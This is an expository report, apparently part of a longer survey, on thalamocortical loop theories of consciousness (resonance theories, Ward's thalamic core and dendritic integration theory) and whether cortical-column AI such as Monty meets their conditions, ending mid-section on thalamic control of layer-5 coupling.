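# Thalamocortical loop theories of consciousness and cortical-column AI

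## The thalamus, the cortical column and the loops between them

Thalamocortical loop theories hold that consciousness depends on two-way signaling between the cerebral cortex and the thalamus. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the thalamus is a paired structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory input reaches the cortex. Some AI designers model their systems on the cortical column, a small vertical group of neurons that may be the cortex's repeating unit. The chief example is Monty, the software of the Thousand Brains Project. If these theories are right, does an AI modeled on cortical columns lack something that consciousness requires?

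The loop theories compete with theories that explain consciousness mainly through the cortex. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) observe that global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting among frontal and parietal areas, gives the thalamus a minor role, and that recurrent processing theory gives it none. Thalamocortical theorists deny that any one cortical area is special and emphasise the cortex's exchange with the thalamus. One family of these theories appeals to synchronised activity across the two structures and another to events inside certain large cortical neurons, but both assume the same wiring.

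### Layers and columns

The cortex is a few millimetres thick and has six layers, numbered from the surface inward. Layer 1 has few cell bodies and consists mostly of fibres, including the topmost branches of much deeper cells. Layers 2 and 3 contain pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, whose axons (output fibres) run largely to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 is full of small, tightly packed cells and receives most of the input from the sensory thalamus. Layer 5 is the main output layer, and layer 6 supplies most of the fibres that run from the cortex back to the thalamus.

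Neurons stacked above one another in the cortex tend to respond to the same patch of skin or retina, an observation that goes back to the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) of the Thousand Brains Project put the width of such a column at 300 to 600 micrometres. Their theory also requires every column to run much the same circuit. This is an old proposal, but it is still a proposal, and the cortex does vary from place to place. Koster and Mo (2026), in *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, point out that frontal areas in rodents largely lack the layer 4 that receives thalamic input elsewhere.

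The thick-tufted layer-5 neuron matters more to the loop theories than any other type of cell. It has a large body and a long apical dendrite, an input branch that climbs through the layers above and spreads into a wide tuft in layer 1. Its basal dendrites stay near the cell body. Thick-tufted cells make up about 17 per cent of layer 5 in the mouse visual cortex, according to *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*. Thin-tufted layer-5 cells send axons to other cortical areas and to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Thick-tufted cells send theirs further down, to the thalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Locally, thin-tufted cells excite thick-tufted ones but get no such input in return, according to *Neocortical layer 5 subclasses* (Moberg and Takahashi, 2022), a review that draws mostly on mice and rats.

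The two ends of a thick-tufted cell also receive different signals. In the touch cortex of rodents, fibres carrying sensory input from the thalamus connect to the basal dendrites, while the tuft receives feedback from other cortical areas and from parts of the thalamus that the cortex drives. When both ends receive input at about the same time, the cell is much more likely to fire a burst of impulses. Dendritic integration theory starts from this mechanism.

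### Inside the thalamus

The thalamus has at least 30 nuclei, or clusters of cells, according to *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness* (Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues, 2024). Its relay cells, which project to the cortex, hardly excite one another, so activity cannot circulate for long within the thalamus alone. It has to go out to the cortex and come back, which is why researchers speak of thalamocortical loops.

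Anatomists sort thalamic nuclei into two classes by the source of their strong input. First-order nuclei receive it from the sense organs or from other structures below the cortex. The standard example is the lateral geniculate nucleus, which receives signals from the retina. Higher-order nuclei receive it mainly from layer 5 of the cortex. The pulvinar is the main higher-order nucleus for vision, and the posterior medial nucleus is the main one for touch in rodents. The distinction is not always sharp, because a higher-order nucleus can also receive signals from below the cortex. *Complementary Organization of Mouse Driver and Modulator Cortico-thalamo-cortical Circuits* (Cassidy, Macias and colleagues, 2025) traced the inputs of pulvinar cells that project to five higher visual areas in the mouse. All five groups of cells received input from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure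 that directs the eyes and head. In primates, that pathway is more selective.

Relay cells are separately classified as core or matrix cells. Core cells project narrowly to the middle cortical layers, matrix cells project widely and mostly to the upper ones, and the two typically contain different calcium-binding proteins. Core cells predominate in first-order nuclei. Matrix cells predominate in most of the intralaminar nuclei, a higher-order group that figures largely in research on wakefulness. However, "higher-order" and "matrix" are not synonyms, since most nuclei contain both cell types, as Whyte and colleagues stress. Individual cells do not always fit neatly into the two types either. *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types* reconstructs single mouse neurons and shows that 79 per cent of the cells outside the sensory and motor relay nuclei have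 branches more than a millimetre long in layer 1, as is typical of matrix cells, but that these cells differ a good deal in the rest of their shape. Older work, and some current work on consciousness, uses the names "specific" and "non-specific" for roughly the same contrast. Aru and colleagues keep those names but apply them to kinds of projection, because they no longer classify a whole nucleus as one or the other.

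The reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of entirely inhibitory cells, surrounds the thalamus. Fibres running in both directions between the thalamus and cortex excite it, and it inhibits the thalamus's relay cells. It inhibits a broader population than the one that excited it, so a strongly active group of relay cells can damp its neighbours. *Region-selective control of the thalamic reticular nucleus* shows in mice that cortical layer 5 excites the nucleus, at least in circuits tied to the frontal cortex. Anatomists had long thought that layer 6 was the only cortical source of this excitation.

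### Three routes

The neuroscientists Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery divided the connections in this system into drivers and modulators. A driver is strong enough to make the receiving cell fire, and it determines what the cell responds to. A modulator adjusts how the cell responds without changing the basic content of what it passes on. For example, cells in the pulvinar need their driver input, from layer 5, to respond to visual stimuli at all, as Cassidy and colleagues report from earlier work. Without their modulator input, from layer 6, they still respond, but at a different rate or with a different sensitivity.

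The sensory route is the most familiar. An axon from the retina drives a relay cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus. The relay cell's axon runs to the primary visual cortex, where it ends mainly in layer 4 and also at the border of layers 5 and 6. Layer 4 excites layer 3 just above it, and layer 3 projects directly to layer 4 of the next visual area, where the pattern repeats. Once a signal reaches the cortex, it can therefore pass up from area to area without returning to the thalamus. Textbook diagrams of the cortical hierarchy usually show this chain.

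Layer 6 sends axons back to the thalamic nucleus that feeds its own column. These axons far outnumber the driving fibres that come up from the senses, but they act as modulators. Many also branch into the reticular nucleus on the way, so one layer-6 cell excites a relay cell directly and inhibits it indirectly. According to *Corticothalamic Pathways From Layer 5*, a 2021 review, the net effect depends on how fast the layer-6 cell is firing, because some of the synapses weaken with repeated use and others strengthen. A deeper group of layer-6 cells projects to higher-order nuclei without branching into the reticular nucleus, and seems to excite them strongly. These deeper cells respond to orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness.

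The transthalamic pathway begins in layer 5 and links one cortical area to another through the thalamus. The axon of a thick-tufted cell runs to movement centres in the midbrain, brainstem or spinal cord and sends a branch to a higher-order thalamic nucleus. The branch forms a driver synapse on a relay cell, which drives the middle layers of a different, usually higher, cortical area. The best-studied case in mice runs from the primary touch cortex through the posterior medial nucleus to the secondary touch cortex. When researchers stimulated the primary area, the secondary area became active, and the activity vanished when they chemically shut down the nucleus. The direct fibres between the two areas were evidently not enough to activate the secondary area in that preparation.

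Cortical areas are thus connected by two routes, one direct and one through the thalamus, which probably carry different signals. Koster and Mo note that the layer-5 cells that feed the thalamus and those that project straight to other cortical areas are largely separate populations. The thick-tufted cells that feed the thalamus also send branches to the movement centres. Because every branch of an axon carries the same impulses, the next cortical area gets a copy of what those centres receive. Hawkins and colleagues take that copy to be a motor command, which would let the receiving area allow for the body's own movements. The recordings that Koster and Mo review mostly fit this idea but do not prove it. None of the experiments on behaving animals has yet isolated a complete transthalamic pathway, because each has manipulated only one part of the pathway, whose fibres also serve other circuits.

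### Where the loop closes

A transthalamic pathway that runs up the hierarchy uses a driver at both of its synapses. In the feedback version, which carries signals from the secondary touch cortex down to the primary one through the same nucleus, layer 5 still drives the relay cell, but the relay cell's endings in the primary area are modulators. These endings cluster in layers 1 and 5, which contain the tufts and cell bodies, respectively, of the thick-tufted cells.

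The asymmetry may exist because a closed circuit made up entirely of drivers could break into uncontrolled oscillation, with each round of activity setting off a stronger one. The "no-strong-loops" hypothesis predicts that brains lack such circuits. Cassidy and colleagues tested this in the mouse pulvinar, and their results fit the prediction. Layer-5 input to the pulvinar came mostly from the primary visual cortex, and layer-5 cells in several higher areas tended not to connect to the relay cells that project back to them. Layer-6 input showed the opposite bias, towards closed circuits. The evidence comes from one nucleus in one species, but it suggests that strong thalamic connections mostly form chains that lead onward, while circuits that return to their starting point contain at least one link that can only adjust activity. Theories that require a loop therefore need to specify which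 of these arrangements they require.

Writers also disagree about whether "driver" and "modulator" describe cells or their connections. Whyte and colleagues apply the terms to cell types, with core cells as drivers and matrix cells as modulators. Koster and Mo classify by target, so cells of the posterior medial nucleus drive the secondary touch cortex and modulate the primary one. Most cells in higher-order nuclei branch to several cortical areas, and electron microscopy has shown that single cells of the posterior medial nucleus can have driver-type endings in the motor cortex and modulator-type endings in the touch cortex. That result favours classifying connections rather than cells, and this report uses the terms that way. The evidence for the driver-modulator scheme is strongest for the senses and for mice. In the frontal cortex, most of the known thalamic circuits appear reciprocal,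 and it is doubtful whether their endings are drivers.

### Why "thick-tufted" and not 5a or 5b

Many papers name layer-5 cells by sublayer, 5a above and 5b below, but the same cell type can be labelled 5a in a Thousand Brains paper and 5b in a paper on consciousness. Moberg and Takahashi place the large thick-tufted cells of rodents in 5b, and Whyte and colleagues follow that usage. Hawkins and colleagues put the large, bursting output cells in 5a. They explain in a footnote that the cell types of the two sublayers are reversed between rodents and primates, and that they use the primate labels.

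Species does not reliably predict the reversal either, so a cell's shape is a safer guide than its sublayer label. Balaram and Kaas (2014), in *Towards a unified scheme of cortical lamination for primary visual cortex*, examined seven primate species and found small cells in 5a and medium and large ones in 5b, the same order as in rodents. In the rodent entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, the large cells are in the upper sublayer instead. The borders also vary within a single area. Ahmed, Duque and colleagues (2026), in *Lamination of primary visual cortex in the macaque*, found three sublayers where the cortex represents central vision and mostly two elsewhere, and reassigned part of the old 5b to 5a.

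### States, contents and two kinds of condition

Researchers use "consciousness" for at least two things. The state of consciousness is whether, and to what degree, a creature is conscious at all; a person in dreamless sleep and the same person awake differ in state. The contents are what the creature is conscious of, such as the taste of coconut or an itch. State is not quite the same as wakefulness, since a dreamer is asleep but conscious. State and contents are also hard to separate, as Aru and colleagues insist, because nobody tastes coconut while unconscious, and a healthy person who is conscious is ordinarily conscious of something. Whyte and colleagues include in contents both what a person perceives and how strong a stimulus must be for the person to notice it. This broad definition makes it easier to establish that the thalamus contributes to contents.

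The other distinction is between two ways consciousness might need the thalamus. An enabling condition is required for something to occur, while a constitutive condition is part of the thing itself. Bread needs both a hot oven and flour, but only the flour is part of the bread. The thalamus might be like the oven, keeping cortical cells excitable enough for a conscious process that takes place entirely in the cortex. Or its exchange with the cortex might be part of the conscious process itself. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) are closer to this second view in *Dendritic integration theory*, where they revive the old idea that the thalamocortical system is the "crucial constituent" of the mechanisms of consciousness.

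Damage to the thalamus cannot by itself show whether its exchange with the cortex enables consciousness or is part of it, because consciousness would fail in either case. The distinction matters greatly for a machine. If the exchange only enables consciousness, a designer might not need to supply a counterpart, either because software has no cells that need waking or because the hardware already fills the role by other means. If the exchange is constitutive, a column system without it lacks part of the process, however well its columns work.

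## Resonance theories: synchronised activity between thalamus and cortex

Resonance theories explain consciousness by the timing of the exchange between thalamus and cortex. The best known comes from the neuroscientists Rodolfo Llinás and Urs Ribary of New York University, who developed it in papers published between 1993 and 2001. On their account, one set of thalamocortical loops carries the contents of experience, and another carries the context that binds those contents together. A unified experience occurs when both sets are active in step, at about 40 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Llinás and Ribary call the exchange a "thalamocortical dialogue" in the subtitle of *Consciousness and the brain* (2001). On this view, consciousness is a joint activity of the two structures, and the thalamus is a constitutive part of it.

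### A loop for content and a loop for context

Each sense has its own specific loop, which runs from first-order nuclei of the thalamus to layer 4 of the cortex and back from layer 6. The non-specific loop runs from the intralaminar nuclei to layer 1 over much of the cortex and back from the deep cortical layers.

Llinás and Ribary based this division partly on brain injuries. Damage to a specific nucleus removes one kind of content. Llinás told the television series NOVA that damage to the visual part of the thalamus and damage to the visual cortex cause the same blindness, and that even a neurologist needs a scan to tell them apart. Extensive damage to the intralaminar nuclei on both sides can leave a patient in a stupor or coma, although the sensory routes still work.

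Neither loop is enough on its own. In *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, Bachmann and Hudetz (2014) write a closely related requirement as C = L × D, where C is consciousness, L is the level of activity set by the non-specific system, and D is the data represented by the specific system. If either L or D is zero, there is no consciousness. Nobody has defined units for L or D, so the formula can't make quantitative predictions, but it does rule out theories in which the two contributions add together and one could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

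The two inputs meet on pyramidal cells in the cortex, with specific input arriving around the middle layers and non-specific input near the top. Each produces a small voltage change that fades as it spreads along the dendrite. If the inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, the changes sum and the cell is likely to fire; otherwise, the first fades before the second arrives. The cell's output then returns to the thalamus and helps to start the next cycle. (Dendritic integration theory later centred on a more specific mechanism inside these cells.) In Llinás and Ribary's theory, the inputs must coincide in many cells at once, scattered over the cortex. Different areas process the colour and shape of a cup, and the theory holds that these belong to one experience because the cells concerned fire in the same cycle, without having to send their results to a common destination.

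### Where the rhythm comes from

Single thalamic cells can supply much of the rhythm. In the early 1980s Llinás and Henrik Jahnsen recorded from slices of guinea-pig thalamus and found that relay cells fire in two modes, depending on their resting voltage. At strongly negative voltages, certain calcium channels become ready to open. A small excitation then opens them together, and the cell fires a short burst and falls silent. At less negative voltages these channels are inactivated, and the cell fires single impulses at a rate that follows its input, a mode called tonic firing. In deep sleep the brainstem releases less of the chemicals that keep relay cells excitable, so the cells fire slow, rhythmic bursts and no longer transmit sensory signals faithfully until waking or dreaming restores tonic firing.

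Tonic cells also do more than relay signals. Pedroarena and Llinás reported in 1997 that thalamic cells held at these less negative voltages oscillate by themselves at around 40 Hz, through calcium channels in their dendrites. Some inhibitory cells in the cortex have a similar intrinsic rhythm. If the thalamic and cortical cells already tend to oscillate at the same rate, weak signals between them can build up a strong joint rhythm, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. This helps the theory because layer 6 only modulates the relay cells of its own nucleus, which leaves a weak link in the specific loop, and a weak link can still keep two oscillators in time.

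It also follows that the brain generates most of this activity itself and the senses only adjust it. Llinás and Denis Paré had argued in 1991 that waking and dreaming are nearly the same state of the thalamocortical system, differing mainly in how much sensory input affects it.

### The 40 Hz recordings

Llinás and Ribary (1993), in *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans*, recorded five healthy adults awake, in deep sleep and in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They used magnetoencephalography, in which sensors outside the head (37 in this study) detect the faint magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce, and filtered the signal to keep the band around 40 Hz. They found large, coherent activity in this band in waking and REM sleep, and very little in deep sleep. In both waking and REM sleep, the rhythms at the back and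 front of the head were out of step by at most 12 or 13 milliseconds. Llinás and Ribary interpreted this delay as a wave of activity that sweeps across the cortex in each cycle.

They also played sounds to the subjects. In waking, a sound reset the rhythm, so the waves began again from the same point in their cycle. Sounds had no such effect in either kind of sleep. This is the study's most interesting result, because it shows that the rhythm can be present without sounds resetting it. This happens in dreaming, when people are conscious but usually not of their surroundings.

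The study had only five participants and compared stages of sleep rather than reports of experience. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. Muscle activity could also explain the rhythm. Whitham and colleagues (2007) temporarily paralysed volunteers and found that much of the electrical activity above 20 Hz at the scalp comes from muscle. This explanation is less likely for REM sleep, when most muscles go slack, though the eye muscles do not. The sensors also pick up mainly the cortex, because the thalamus lies deep in the head. The recordings show a cortical rhythm that comes and goes with the state of consciousness, and Llinás and Ribary inferred the thalamic half of the loop from physiology in animals.

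Joliot, Ribary and Llinás (1994), in *Human oscillatory brain activity near 40 Hz coexists with cognitive temporal binding*, linked the rhythm to what people reported hearing. They played pairs of clicks a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds apart. When the gap was less than about 12 milliseconds, listeners heard one click and the recording showed one 40 Hz response. At longer gaps, a second response appeared abruptly, at about the point where listeners began to hear two clicks. The researchers proposed that the brain binds whatever falls within 12 to 15 milliseconds, roughly half a cycle at 40 Hz, into one event. The recordings and reports agree closely, but the auditory system might fail to separate two close clicks at some earlier stage. That failure would produce both the single 40 Hz response and the report of one click, without one explaining the other.

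Llinás, Leznik and Urbano (2002) tested the coincidence mechanism directly in *Temporal binding via cortical coincidence detection of specific and nonspecific thalamocortical inputs*. They cut slices of mouse brain that preserved the fibres between thalamus and cortex, and stained them with a dye whose optical signal changes with voltage, so that a camera could film activity spreading through the cortical layers. They then stimulated a specific nucleus for touch, an intralaminar nucleus, or both at once. Joint stimulation at about 40 Hz produced a larger cortical response than the two separate responses added together. The theory needs this multiplying effect, and the inputs came through the pathways it proposes. But because the electrodes set the timing, the experiment cannot show that an intact brain synchronises the two inputs on its own. It also cannot show that synchronised inputs produce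 experience.

### Ward's thalamic dynamic core

Lawrence Ward, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, agrees that synchrony matters but places experience in the thalamus itself. In *The thalamic dynamic core theory of conscious experience* (2011), Ward proposes that basic awareness arises from synchronised activity in the dendrites of thalamic relay cells. The cortex works out possible contents of experience, according to the abstract of Ward's lecture *The Role of the Thalamus in Human Consciousness*. Competition within the reticular nucleus then selects some of these contents for a "dynamic core" of synchronised thalamic cells, which changes from moment to moment as cells join and leave.

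Ward's leading argument is that people experience the results of the brain's computations but never the computations themselves. For example, in a 1966 experiment, people memorised a few digits and then judged whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit on the list added 25 to 35 milliseconds to the response time, which suggests a rapid search through the list, but people are not aware of searching. Ward reasons that if experience arose in the cortex, more of the cortex's work should be open to introspection.

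This argument proves less than Ward wants. It shows that most cortical activity is unconscious, but cortical theories already attribute experience to only some cortical activity. The thalamus also does unconscious work, such as relaying raw signals from the retina. Ward responds by confining the core mainly to matrix cells in the non-sensory nuclei, but a cortical theorist can narrow the cortical candidate in the same way. Ward's examples also cast doubt on the 12-to-15-millisecond unit of Joliot and colleagues. The slides cite an estimate that people can consciously follow a flashing light at only four or five flashes a second, or one every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so a unit that describes how clicks fuse may not apply to experience in general.

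The clinical evidence is stronger. In one study cited in the slides, of patients in a vegetative state, who sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness, the thalamus was damaged in every case caused by lack of oxygen. In another study, vegetative patients had lost about 30 per cent of the cells in the dorsomedial nucleus, a higher-order nucleus connected to much of the cortex, whereas moderately disabled patients had lost less than 5 per cent. Ward also cites the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who lived for about a decade in a vegetative state and whose autopsy showed massive damage to the thalamus and comparatively little to the cortex. These cases count against purely cortical theories, but they do not favour Ward over Llinás and Ribary, because losing the thalamus also destroys every loop that runs through it.

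The two theories disagree about what happens when the cortex is lost. Llinás holds that consciousness can fail because of a fault in the cortex, the thalamus or the connections between them. Ward holds that losing a cortical area removes only the contents which that area computes, and that even a person with no working cortex could have feelings and "vague unintegrated sensations". The slides illustrate this with a child with hydranencephaly, born with most of her cortex missing, who reacts to the presence of her brother. If such children's reactions are signs of experience, they are some evidence that consciousness can survive with very little cortex. They are weaker evidence that the thalamus is responsible, since the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker used these children to argue for the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, instead.

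Anatomy also supports Ward's theory less than it first seems to. Ward stresses that about nine-tenths of the fibres between cortex and thalamus run towards the thalamus, which would fit the idea that the cortex displays its results there. But thalamic relay cells hardly excite one another, so a synchronised core in the thalamus cannot sustain itself without the cortex and the reticular nucleus. Ward's theory therefore needs the loop as much as Llinás and Ribary's does. In their theory the whole loop constitutes experience, while in Ward's the cortical part only enables experience and supplies its contents. It is hard to see what experiment could decide between these views. Closer To Truth's *Ward's Thalamic Dynamic Core and Min's Thalamic Reticular Gate* notes that almost any intervention on either the thalamus or the cortex disturbs the other, and that Ward accepts this as the main obstacle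 to falsifying his theory.

The same essay describes a disagreement over firing modes. Ward, like Llinás, associates tonic firing with waking consciousness and bursts with sleep. Byoung-Kyong Min, whose related theory makes the reticular nucleus the gate to awareness, considers bursting the conscious mode. The evidence does not clearly favour either view. Slow bursting accompanies deep sleep, but Mircea Steriade and colleagues reported in 1993 that some intralaminar cells in cats fire very fast bursts, repeated at about 40 Hz, during waking and REM sleep.

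Ward has since revised his account of the core. Ward and Guevara (2022), in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, identify consciousness with the electromagnetic field that the synchronised thalamic cells generate. Fields from nearby sources add together at every point almost instantly, so the field combines information that the cells themselves could combine only through slower synapses. Ward and Guevara admit that they cannot yet say what distinguishes this field from the brain's unconscious ones. They consider strength alone a poor criterion because it would deny awareness to small animals. On the 2011 version, a machine might be conscious if it had the right pattern of synchronised activity, but on the 2022 version it would need the right physical field, and Ward and Guevara treat consciousness as a property of living things in any case.

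### Gamma rhythms in unconscious brains

Gamma rhythms (about 30 to 80 Hz) also occur in brains that are almost certainly unconscious. Charles Gray and Wolf Singer used anaesthetised cats in the experiments that made 40 Hz synchrony famous in the late 1980s. *Volatile anesthetics enhance flash-induced gamma oscillations in rat visual cortex* (Imas et al., 2005) found that anaesthetic gases could strengthen the gamma response to a flash of light. Generalised epileptic seizures, in which people lose consciousness, are also highly synchronised. Steriade and colleagues reported in 1996 that rhythms of 30 to 40 Hz can be synchronised between thalamus and cortex in anaesthetised cats, which is the most awkward of these findings for a theory about loops. So neither gamma activity nor thalamocortical synchrony in that band is sufficient for consciousness.

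The best reply is that Llinás and Ribary's theory requires specific and non-specific inputs to coincide over a large part of the cortex, cycle after cycle, and a gamma rhythm in one place is no evidence of that. The cortex can produce a local gamma rhythm largely by itself. Lewis, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, used light to activate cortical cells with precise timing and found that the local cortical circuit resonates in the gamma band. The circuit also transmits input that matches its resonance most effectively, which supports Llinás and Ribary's general idea that rhythm controls transmission.

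Local and widespread synchrony also differ in perception experiments. In one that Ward cites, researchers flashed words between masking patterns so that people saw some and missed others. Seen and missed words raised local gamma activity by similar amounts, but only seen words produced gamma synchrony between distant regions. Similarly, in a companion study of anaesthesia in rats, Imas and colleagues found that the gases that strengthened the local gamma response reduced the exchange of information between the front and back of the cortex at gamma frequencies. Bachmann and Hudetz describe a human study in which three anaesthetics all suppressed communication from frontal to parietal areas more than communication in the other direction. They grant that this effect might be purely cortical, but suggest that it may reflect the loss of non-specific thalamic input, which is heaviest towards the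 front of the brain.

The 1996 findings in cats need a different explanation. Under that anaesthetic, the fast rhythms are superimposed on a slow oscillation that silences the cortex about once a second, so synchrony doesn't last as long as it does in natural waking. Seizures are harder to explain because their synchrony can be both widespread and sustained. Ward and Guevara respond by requiring the activity to be complex as well as integrated, with many different patterns available to it. This requirement is plausible, and other theories of consciousness have similar ones, but it means that complexity now explains part of what the theory originally attributed to resonance.

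The reply also weakens the 1993 evidence. If a gamma rhythm in the cortex does not show that the loop is working in an anaesthetised rat, it does not show this in a waking person either. The narrower claim about coincidence still stands, and the slice experiment supports it better than any recording from outside the head does.

More recent research still focuses on thalamocortical loops but gives less weight to the 40 Hz frequency. In their 2024 review, Whyte and colleagues attribute the continuity of experience to sustained coherent activity in these loops, but they trace other features of experience to different parts of the circuit, such as the convergence of corticothalamic fibres and inhibition from the reticular nucleus. In *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes* (2023), Müller, Munn and colleagues built a large computer model of the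 cortex and thalamus. Stimulating the matrix cells in the model speeds recovery from the anaesthetic propofol, as stimulating the intralaminar region does in macaques. This supports the non-specific half of Llinás and Ribary's theory, but it doesn't show that non-specific input has to coincide with specific input at a particular frequency. The closest thing to a new test of Ward's theory is a set of recordings from the human thalamus published in *Science* in 2025. The Psychologist describes them as a good fit, though they would fit Llinás and Ribary's theory about as well.

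### What a system would need

Conditions 1 to 6 below come from Llinás and Ribary. Resonance theories also need condition 7 to account for seizures. Conditions 8 and 9 apply only on Ward's view.

1. **Two kinds of signal.** One carries particular contents to particular places, and the other reaches most of the system at once and carries context.
2. **Closed loops.** The units that receive each signal send output back to its source, and that output affects what the source sends next.
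3. **Coincidence.** Both signals converge on the same units, and their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.
4. **Shared timing.** Whether the signals combine depends on when they arrive, and units far apart keep to a common rhythm. In the brain this is about 40 Hz. Nothing in the mechanism shows that a system made of faster or slower parts would need the same figure.
5. **Activity of its own.** The loops keep running without outside input, as in dreaming, and input adjusts activity that is already under way.
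6. **A change of mode.** The same units can switch between a state that supports the joint rhythm and one that prevents it, as relay cells do between waking and deep sleep.
7. **Variety.** The synchronised activity can take many different patterns, unlike the uniform activity of a seizure.
8. **A central core (Ward).** A thalamus, or a counterpart of it, receives the results of computations done elsewhere, selects among them by competition, and holds the selected ones in synchronised activity.
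9. **The right physical field (Ward and Guevara).** The core's activity generates an integrated and complex electromagnetic field, in a living system.

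## Dendritic integration theory: coupling inside layer-5 neurons

Dendritic integration theory ties consciousness to apical coupling within individual neurons, chiefly the thick-tufted neurons of layer 5, whereas resonance theories require two inputs to coincide in many pyramidal neurons at once. A cell is apically coupled when input to its apical dendrite can change the firing of its cell body. According to the theory, the higher-order thalamus maintains this coupling, and the coupled cells send their output back to the thalamus, forming a loop. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum introduced the theory in 2020, and Bachmann and colleagues developed its account of the thalamus the same year. Researchers had already known about the underlying cellular mechanism for two decades, and the evidence for that mechanism is much firmer than the evidence for the theory.

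### From one spike to a burst

The tuft is so far from the cell body that most of the effect of its input fades on the way. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann measured this in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (1999), using slices of rat touch cortex with electrodes at the cell body and at two points along the apical dendrite. In one cell, they injected a current of 0.3 nanoamperes, shaped like a natural input, 770 micrometres from the cell body. The voltage at the cell body changed by only 1.4 millivolts, far too little to make the cell fire.

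Layer-5 pyramidal neurons can start an impulse in two places. Ordinary impulses, or sodium spikes, begin in the axon close to the cell body and last about a millisecond. Near the top of the apical dendrite, calcium channels can open together and produce a calcium spike. *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* (Larkum, 2013) reports that these spikes can last up to 50 milliseconds in brain slices. A calcium spike is strong enough to make the cell body fire repeatedly, but its threshold is high, and input to the tuft, the branches at the top of the dendrite, rarely reaches it alone.

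A sodium spike lowers this threshold. When basal input makes the cell fire, the spike travels out along the axon and back up the apical dendrite. If the tuft is receiving input then, the returning spike and the tuft input together trigger a calcium spike. The calcium spike spreads down to the cell body, which fires once or twice more. The first spike of the burst needs only basal input, but the later ones also need tuft input. Larkum and colleagues named this sequence backpropagation-activated calcium spike firing, or BAC firing.

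They found it in all 27 cells they tested. When a sodium spike had just travelled back to the dendrite, triggering a calcium spike there took 1.1 nA on average, about half the current otherwise needed. The resulting burst averaged 2.2 spikes at about 100 per second; Larkum's later review gives two to four spikes at about 200 per second. In the cell described above, the 0.3 nA that had almost no effect alone set off a burst when it followed a sodium spike.

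The dendritic input worked best 3 to 7 milliseconds after the spike at the cell body. Between 10 and 130 milliseconds after it, a calcium spike was slightly harder to trigger than with no earlier spike. Larkum's review gives a wider window of 30 milliseconds. Part of the difference is that the narrower figure applies to the weakest dendritic input that works, and stronger input can produce a burst at other intervals. Among rat pyramidal cells in layers 2/3, 5 and 6, those in layer 5 seem to have the widest window (Ledergerber and Larkum, 2012, *The Time Window for Generation*). Thirty milliseconds is a little more than one cycle at 40 Hz, so BAC firing could also detect the coincidences that Llinás and Ribary's theory requires, as Larkum and colleagues suggested in 1999.

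Inhibition can stop the burst without silencing the cell. In all five pairs of connected cells, a single impulse from one inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and the extra sodium spikes but left the first sodium spike intact. Electrically stimulating inhibitory fibres blocked the burst for up to 400 milliseconds. When the researchers stimulated fibres in layer 1 instead of injecting current, only three of ten cells produced a full calcium spike. In the other seven, the spike was smaller or absent until a drug weakened inhibition. Every cell therefore has the mechanism, but whether it operates depends on the surrounding circuit, which always supplies some inhibition under natural conditions.

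### One cell in two loops

Pyramidal cells elsewhere also fire bursts when inputs to their two ends coincide. Larkum describes similar behaviour in the hippocampus. The thick-tufted cells of layer 5 differ in where their inputs come from and where their output goes.

Sensory signals reach the basal dendrites, and feedback reaches the apical tufts. Only about a tenth of the inputs in layer 1 come from nearby neurons, so the tuft receives most of its input from distant ones. Larkum interprets this arrangement as a comparison between data and prediction. The basal input carries evidence of, say, a vertical edge, the apical input carries a prediction from the rest of the brain that the edge should be there, and the cell bursts if the two agree.

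These cells drive the higher-order thalamus, which projects widely over the cortex. Aru and colleagues conclude that a burst in a few columns could reach the whole thalamocortical system, and call this arrangement a thalamocortical broadcasting system. It resembles the broadcasting in global workspace theory, but the hub is in the thalamus. Bachmann and colleagues add that prefrontal and parietal areas have particularly strong connections to this part of the thalamus, which would explain why these areas so often stand out in brain scans when people report seeing something.

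The higher-order thalamus projects back to the apical dendrites of the cells that drive it. These return connections are modulatory, so the loop fits the no-strong-loops hypothesis, but two anatomical findings make the loop less certain than it appears in the diagrams.

The first is that, in rodents, the layer-5 cells that drive the thalamus are separate from those that project to other cortical areas, which makes it doubtful that single cells join the two loops. Aru and colleagues acknowledge the problem and, if forced to choose, favor the thick-tufted cells, which drive the thalamus. These cells would then take part in the corticocortical loop mainly by receiving input through their tufts, and Aru and colleagues concede that direct evidence even for this is scarce.

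The other is Cassidy and colleagues' result in the mouse pulvinar, where layer-5 cells in several higher areas tended not to connect to the relay cells that project back to them. The signal might still return by a longer route, through neighbouring cells or another area, since higher-order nuclei project so widely. But Bachmann and colleagues require a return to "the same" neurons, so a longer route would satisfy only a weaker version of their theory.

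Human cells raise a further doubt because their apical dendrites are longer than those of rats, and the two ends are electrically more separate. Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023), in *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, point out that this makes a calcium spike less likely to trigger firing at the cell body, but could make the coupling more specific when it occurs. Aru and colleagues wrote in 2019 that virtually nothing was known about where human layer-5 cells send their axons.

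### How the thalamus could hold the coupling open

Besides sending input to the tuft, the thalamus helps couple the apical dendrites of layer-5 cells to their cell bodies, as Suzuki and Larkum found in 2020. In awake mice, stimulating the dendrites made the cell bodies fire rapidly, but under several anaesthetics it did not. Inactivating the posterior medial nucleus, the higher-order thalamic nucleus for touch, decoupled the dendrites from the cell bodies even in awake mice.

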